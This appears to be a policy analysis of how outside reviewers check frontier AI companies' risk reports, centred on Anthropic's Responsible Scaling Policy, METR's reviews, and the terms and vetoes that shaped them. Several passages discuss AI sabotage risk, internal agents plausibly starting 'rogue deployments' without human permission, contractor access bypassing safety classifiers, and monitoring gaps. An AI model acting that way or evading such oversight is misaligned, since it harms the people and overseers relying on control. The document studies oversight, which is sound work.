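Anthropic has also redefined "highly capable" twice. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April, version 3.1 clarified that "progress" meant progress in AI capabilities, not researcher productivity. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives two ways to cross the threshold. Either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

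Doubling the speed of progress is a demanding test because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years in one would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Growing 40-fold in a year would be only about 1.7 times the normal speed, so it would not count.

Anthropic also decided in version 3.4 that the threshold isn't crossed if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. AI could therefore do much of the research without making an outside review compulsory, as long as overall progress stayed steady and the models could not yet replace the whole research staff. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend might well continue instead of speeding up. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but less sense for deciding when a company needs a second reviewer. An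 outsider would also struggle to tell whether Anthropic had applied the test correctly.

### The Trust's power to ask for a review

Version 3.2 of the policy, in effect since 29 April, lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and requires the Trust to approve the choice of reviewers, according to the company's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust is a body of trustees that helps choose the company's board. These powers partly answer Williams and Freund's complaint that the policy required outside review too rarely. The change came two days after METR sent Anthropic its completed critique of the February report, though Anthropic doesn't connect the two.

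The main terms changed as follows:

| Term | Version 3.0 (February) | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| When review is compulsory | Highly capable model and significantly redacted report | Same rule, with "highly capable" redefined in 3.1 and 3.4 |
| Who else can call for one | Nobody | The Trust, from 3.2 |
| Who chooses the reviewers | Anthropic, after consulting the board and the Trust | The Trust must also approve them, from 3.2 |
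| What a reviewer receives | The report, almost unredacted | Possibly only some sections, from 3.4 |
| Staff who see the unredacted report | All with regular clearance | At least 200, from 3.4 |

The Trust can request a review of any Risk Report or any part of one, regardless of the model's abilities or how few redactions the report has. The review may be public or private, and Anthropic doesn't specify who decides. A private review could still correct the company's thinking, but it wouldn't directly benefit the public.

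The Next Web and thezvi both pointed out that the Trust had not used this power for the August 2026 report. Anthropic used that report to correct an earlier risk rating, which seems a particularly good occasion for an outside review. thezvi thought the Trust should at least request one next time.

The last row of the table matters because, according to Anthropic, staff who have read the full report can object to excessive redactions in the public version. Anthropic narrowed this group because some information was both relevant to risk and highly sensitive, but all staff with regular clearance still get a version with minimal redactions.

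Anthropic also loosened its commitment to internal review. In version 3.0, it promised that "separate internal reviewers" would look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. In version 3.4, it promises to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback" on the same points, but no longer commits to using separate reviewers.

### Who may act as a reviewer

Anthropic requires outside reviewers to have significant experience in testing for dangerous capabilities, and especially to know how such tests can give misleading results. Neither the organisation nor the people involved in the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers also may not be relatives or housemates of anyone on Anthropic's staff, or have a similarly close personal relationship with them. These restrictions also apply to the reviewers' managers.

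The rule on incentives is weaker. Reviewers should have reasons to be candid, and Anthropic gives the example of excluding teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on working with Anthropic and similar companies, but few organisations are that dependent. METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong relationships with AI companies and that this has affected some of its judgement calls. It would probably still pass Anthropic's test, as would most reviewers with enough experience to be useful.

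### What the reviewer sees, and when

In a formal review, the reviewer receives the Risk Report with only the redactions Anthropic needs to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer judges whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether any key claims are wrong. The reviewer also recommends ways to reduce the risk and assesses whether the public redactions are justified.

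Under the policy, Anthropic promises the reviewer access to the report but not to models, raw survey answers, training code or employees. It expects to spend "some time" answering questions. With only the guaranteed access, a reviewer could have found the coarse "<50%" survey option if Anthropic had described it, but would have had little chance of discovering the faulty reward code or the contractor platforms that bypassed the classifiers.

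Since version 3.4, Anthropic can also split a report among several reviewers, as long as every section has at least one reviewer. This should improve reviews of subjects outside METR's expertise, such as biology. But no reviewer has to see the whole argument, so reviewers could miss an assumption in one section that conflicts with a fact in another.

Anthropic's policy doesn't require outside review before a release. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every new model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish its own analysis of that model's risks, but the rules on outside review don't cover this analysis. Even for a full Risk Report, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust. The outside reviewer receives it within a week of the board and the Trust receiving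 it. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the outside review before the board and the Trust consider the report, but it hasn't committed to this.

Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. METR's experience suggests that this deadline would be tight. METR took 21 days to produce both versions of its review of the 2026 sabotage report, but 52 days to complete its review of the five pages on automated research. A full Risk Report has about a hundred pages. Allowing more time would make the review more thorough but also less current. The August report described Anthropic's models and activities as of 15 July and came out on 14 August. A reviewer who started that day and took 30 days would have published about two months after 15 July.

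Anthropic also commissions a different kind of outside review about once a year, to check whether it has kept its main procedural commitments. Anthropic says this review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A compliance reviewer could confirm that the February report was published on time and covered every required topic, but not notice if it rated biological risk too low.

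### Other developers' policies and the law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave more to their own discretion. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, says the company will bring in outsiders to test a model's capabilities if it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also allows outside evaluation but does not require it before every release. When either company commissions tests, the outsiders can measure a model's capabilities themselves, which provides stronger evidence than a critique of a report. But neither policy gives an outside body the power to demand such tests.

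The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Signing it is voluntary but can help developers show that they comply with the AI Act. For models with systemic risk, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to testing by their own staff. The outside tests are part of the risk assessment that a developer has to carry out before placing the model on the EU market, so they should normally precede release.

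The Code lets a developer skip the outside tests in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. The second is when the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The first exception creates a problem like the one in Anthropic's policy, because the developer's own comparison of the two models can determine whether an outsider tests the new one. The outside tests cover what a model can do and don't include recalculating its training compute.

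Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Because the audits aren't tied to releases, a developer could release several models between audits. If auditors check only whether developers follow their written safety policies, they could approve a developer whose estimates were badly wrong.

### The terms METR accepted

METR signed a mutual non-disclosure agreement with Anthropic, and as a result Anthropic checked all three of METR's reviews before publication. The terms and edits were slightly different each time:

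| Review | Anthropic's rights before publication | Edits METR reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report, October 2025 | Check for confidential information | None |
| Sabotage report, March 2026 | Check for confidential information, plus a general veto | One minor issue reworded |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Check for confidential information, plus a general veto | None |

In 2025 Anthropic and METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks but would not approve METR's conclusions about safety. METR considered this reasonable, given how sensitive the material was, and said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. Without such an arrangement, Anthropic would have had good reason to share less.

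That argument justifies letting a company remove trade secrets, but it doesn't justify a general veto, which would also let the company suppress criticism. METR explained that Anthropic had the veto for the 2026 reviews because the process was still a pilot, and that it hoped Anthropic would only be able to make redactions in future. If Anthropic had redacted anything from the 2026 reviews, METR could have told readers.

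The public would never see a vetoed review. METR had a partial safeguard because Anthropic allowed it to say publicly that a review was under way. If METR had announced a review and then published nothing, people could have asked why, but they would not have learned what METR had found. The safeguard would also have been useless if METR had never announced the review.

A veto can also affect a published review if the reviewer softens a criticism in advance to avoid a dispute. METR's list of edits would not show such softening. These three reviews are still fairly reassuring, because METR's May review called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and Anthropic allowed the review to be published without edits.

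The veto also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's own policy on formal reviews. Under version 3.0, formal reviewers must protect confidential information, such as a model's size and cost, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. METR began its review of the automated-research section ten days after that version took effect. Anthropic was still free to keep its veto because a formal review wasn't required for Opus 4.6, and it did.

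### Redactions and omissions

Anthropic also asked METR to judge whether its redactions were fair. METR found all five redactions in the 2026 sabotage report appropriate, but it corrected some of the explanations. One of the four that Anthropic had labelled as protecting intellectual property contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. METR would have labelled another redaction as protecting "operational security" as well as public safety. It also thought Anthropic could publish part of one redacted passage with little downside.

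These are small corrections, but they give readers some assurance that the redactions don't hide anything important. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out information that Anthropic shared only in private messages. The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions, but the messages contained several useful facts, such as the methodological problems with the SHADE-Arena test. Readers know about those problems because METR included them in its review and Anthropic did not remove them. A reviewer who can publish such facts may therefore tell the public more than one who is only asked to approve the redactions.

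### METR's own assessment of four companies

METR negotiated better terms for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It also chose the question and made its own argument, using evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, whereas in its reviews for Anthropic it had criticised an argument that the company had written.

METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies in February and March 2026 could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. The companies also shared private information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources to assess the agents' means, motive and opportunity.

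METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. METR was not reviewing a company document that made these claims, so it did not have to start from a company's own list of dangers.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. Finally, METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

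A company could redact confidential facts, such as a detail about its monitoring system, but it could not control METR's conclusions, such as whether that system was adequate. Redactions could still make a conclusion less convincing by removing facts that supported it. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this was subjective. It stated that no other redacted information was important to its conclusions.

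Any company could also withdraw at any time before approving the release of its private information, and the public would not know that it had taken part. Since METR wrote the private reports first, a company could apparently read METR's findings about itself and then leave. This right to withdraw is weaker than a veto, because one company's departure could not stop METR from publishing a report about the others. But it creates a similar bias, since the companies with the most worrying results would have the strongest reason to leave.

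METR was unusually open about its other compromises. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Most careful reviewers would leave out a weak claim, but this favors the companies if flattering claims aren't held to the same standard. METR stood by its conclusions and called the project an excellent step forward, but it wanted future assessments to have clearer rules on what companies must disclose.

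METR designed the assessment to cover a company as a whole and to repeat periodically, not as a check before release. Another is tentatively planned for late 2026. This design suits the danger being studied, because a company's own staff may use a model long before the public can. But a periodic assessment could miss a model that the company started using the week after the assessment ended.

### Evaluators inside the company

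The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could fill some of the gaps in these reviews. An evaluator who works inside a company can look at the records instead of relying on an employee's answer. The evaluator could then sample what the reward code receives, or test the classifiers from a contractor's account.

METR's embedded red-teaming exercise is a small precedent. A member of Anthropic's staff arranged it separately from the Frontier Risk Report, and METR used some of the findings as evidence in that report. OpenAI's November agreements tie access to what each assessment needs, so much will depend on who decides what is needed. An evaluator who has to justify each request in advance may never find a problem that nobody suspected.

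An embedded evaluator will see more trade secrets than someone who reads a report, so the company will have a stronger case for checking what the evaluator plans to publish. The terms that METR obtained for its Frontier Risk Report would be a good minimum if they left out the right to withdraw silently.

Members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about three incidents involving its AI agents, which the company had agreed to investigate further with METR. In the letter, published by the Office of Representative Casar, they asked Anthropic to commit to a date for releasing a complete timeline, the results of its experiments and METR's findings in full. They also asked whether the company would hold back comparable training runs or deployments until METR had finished.
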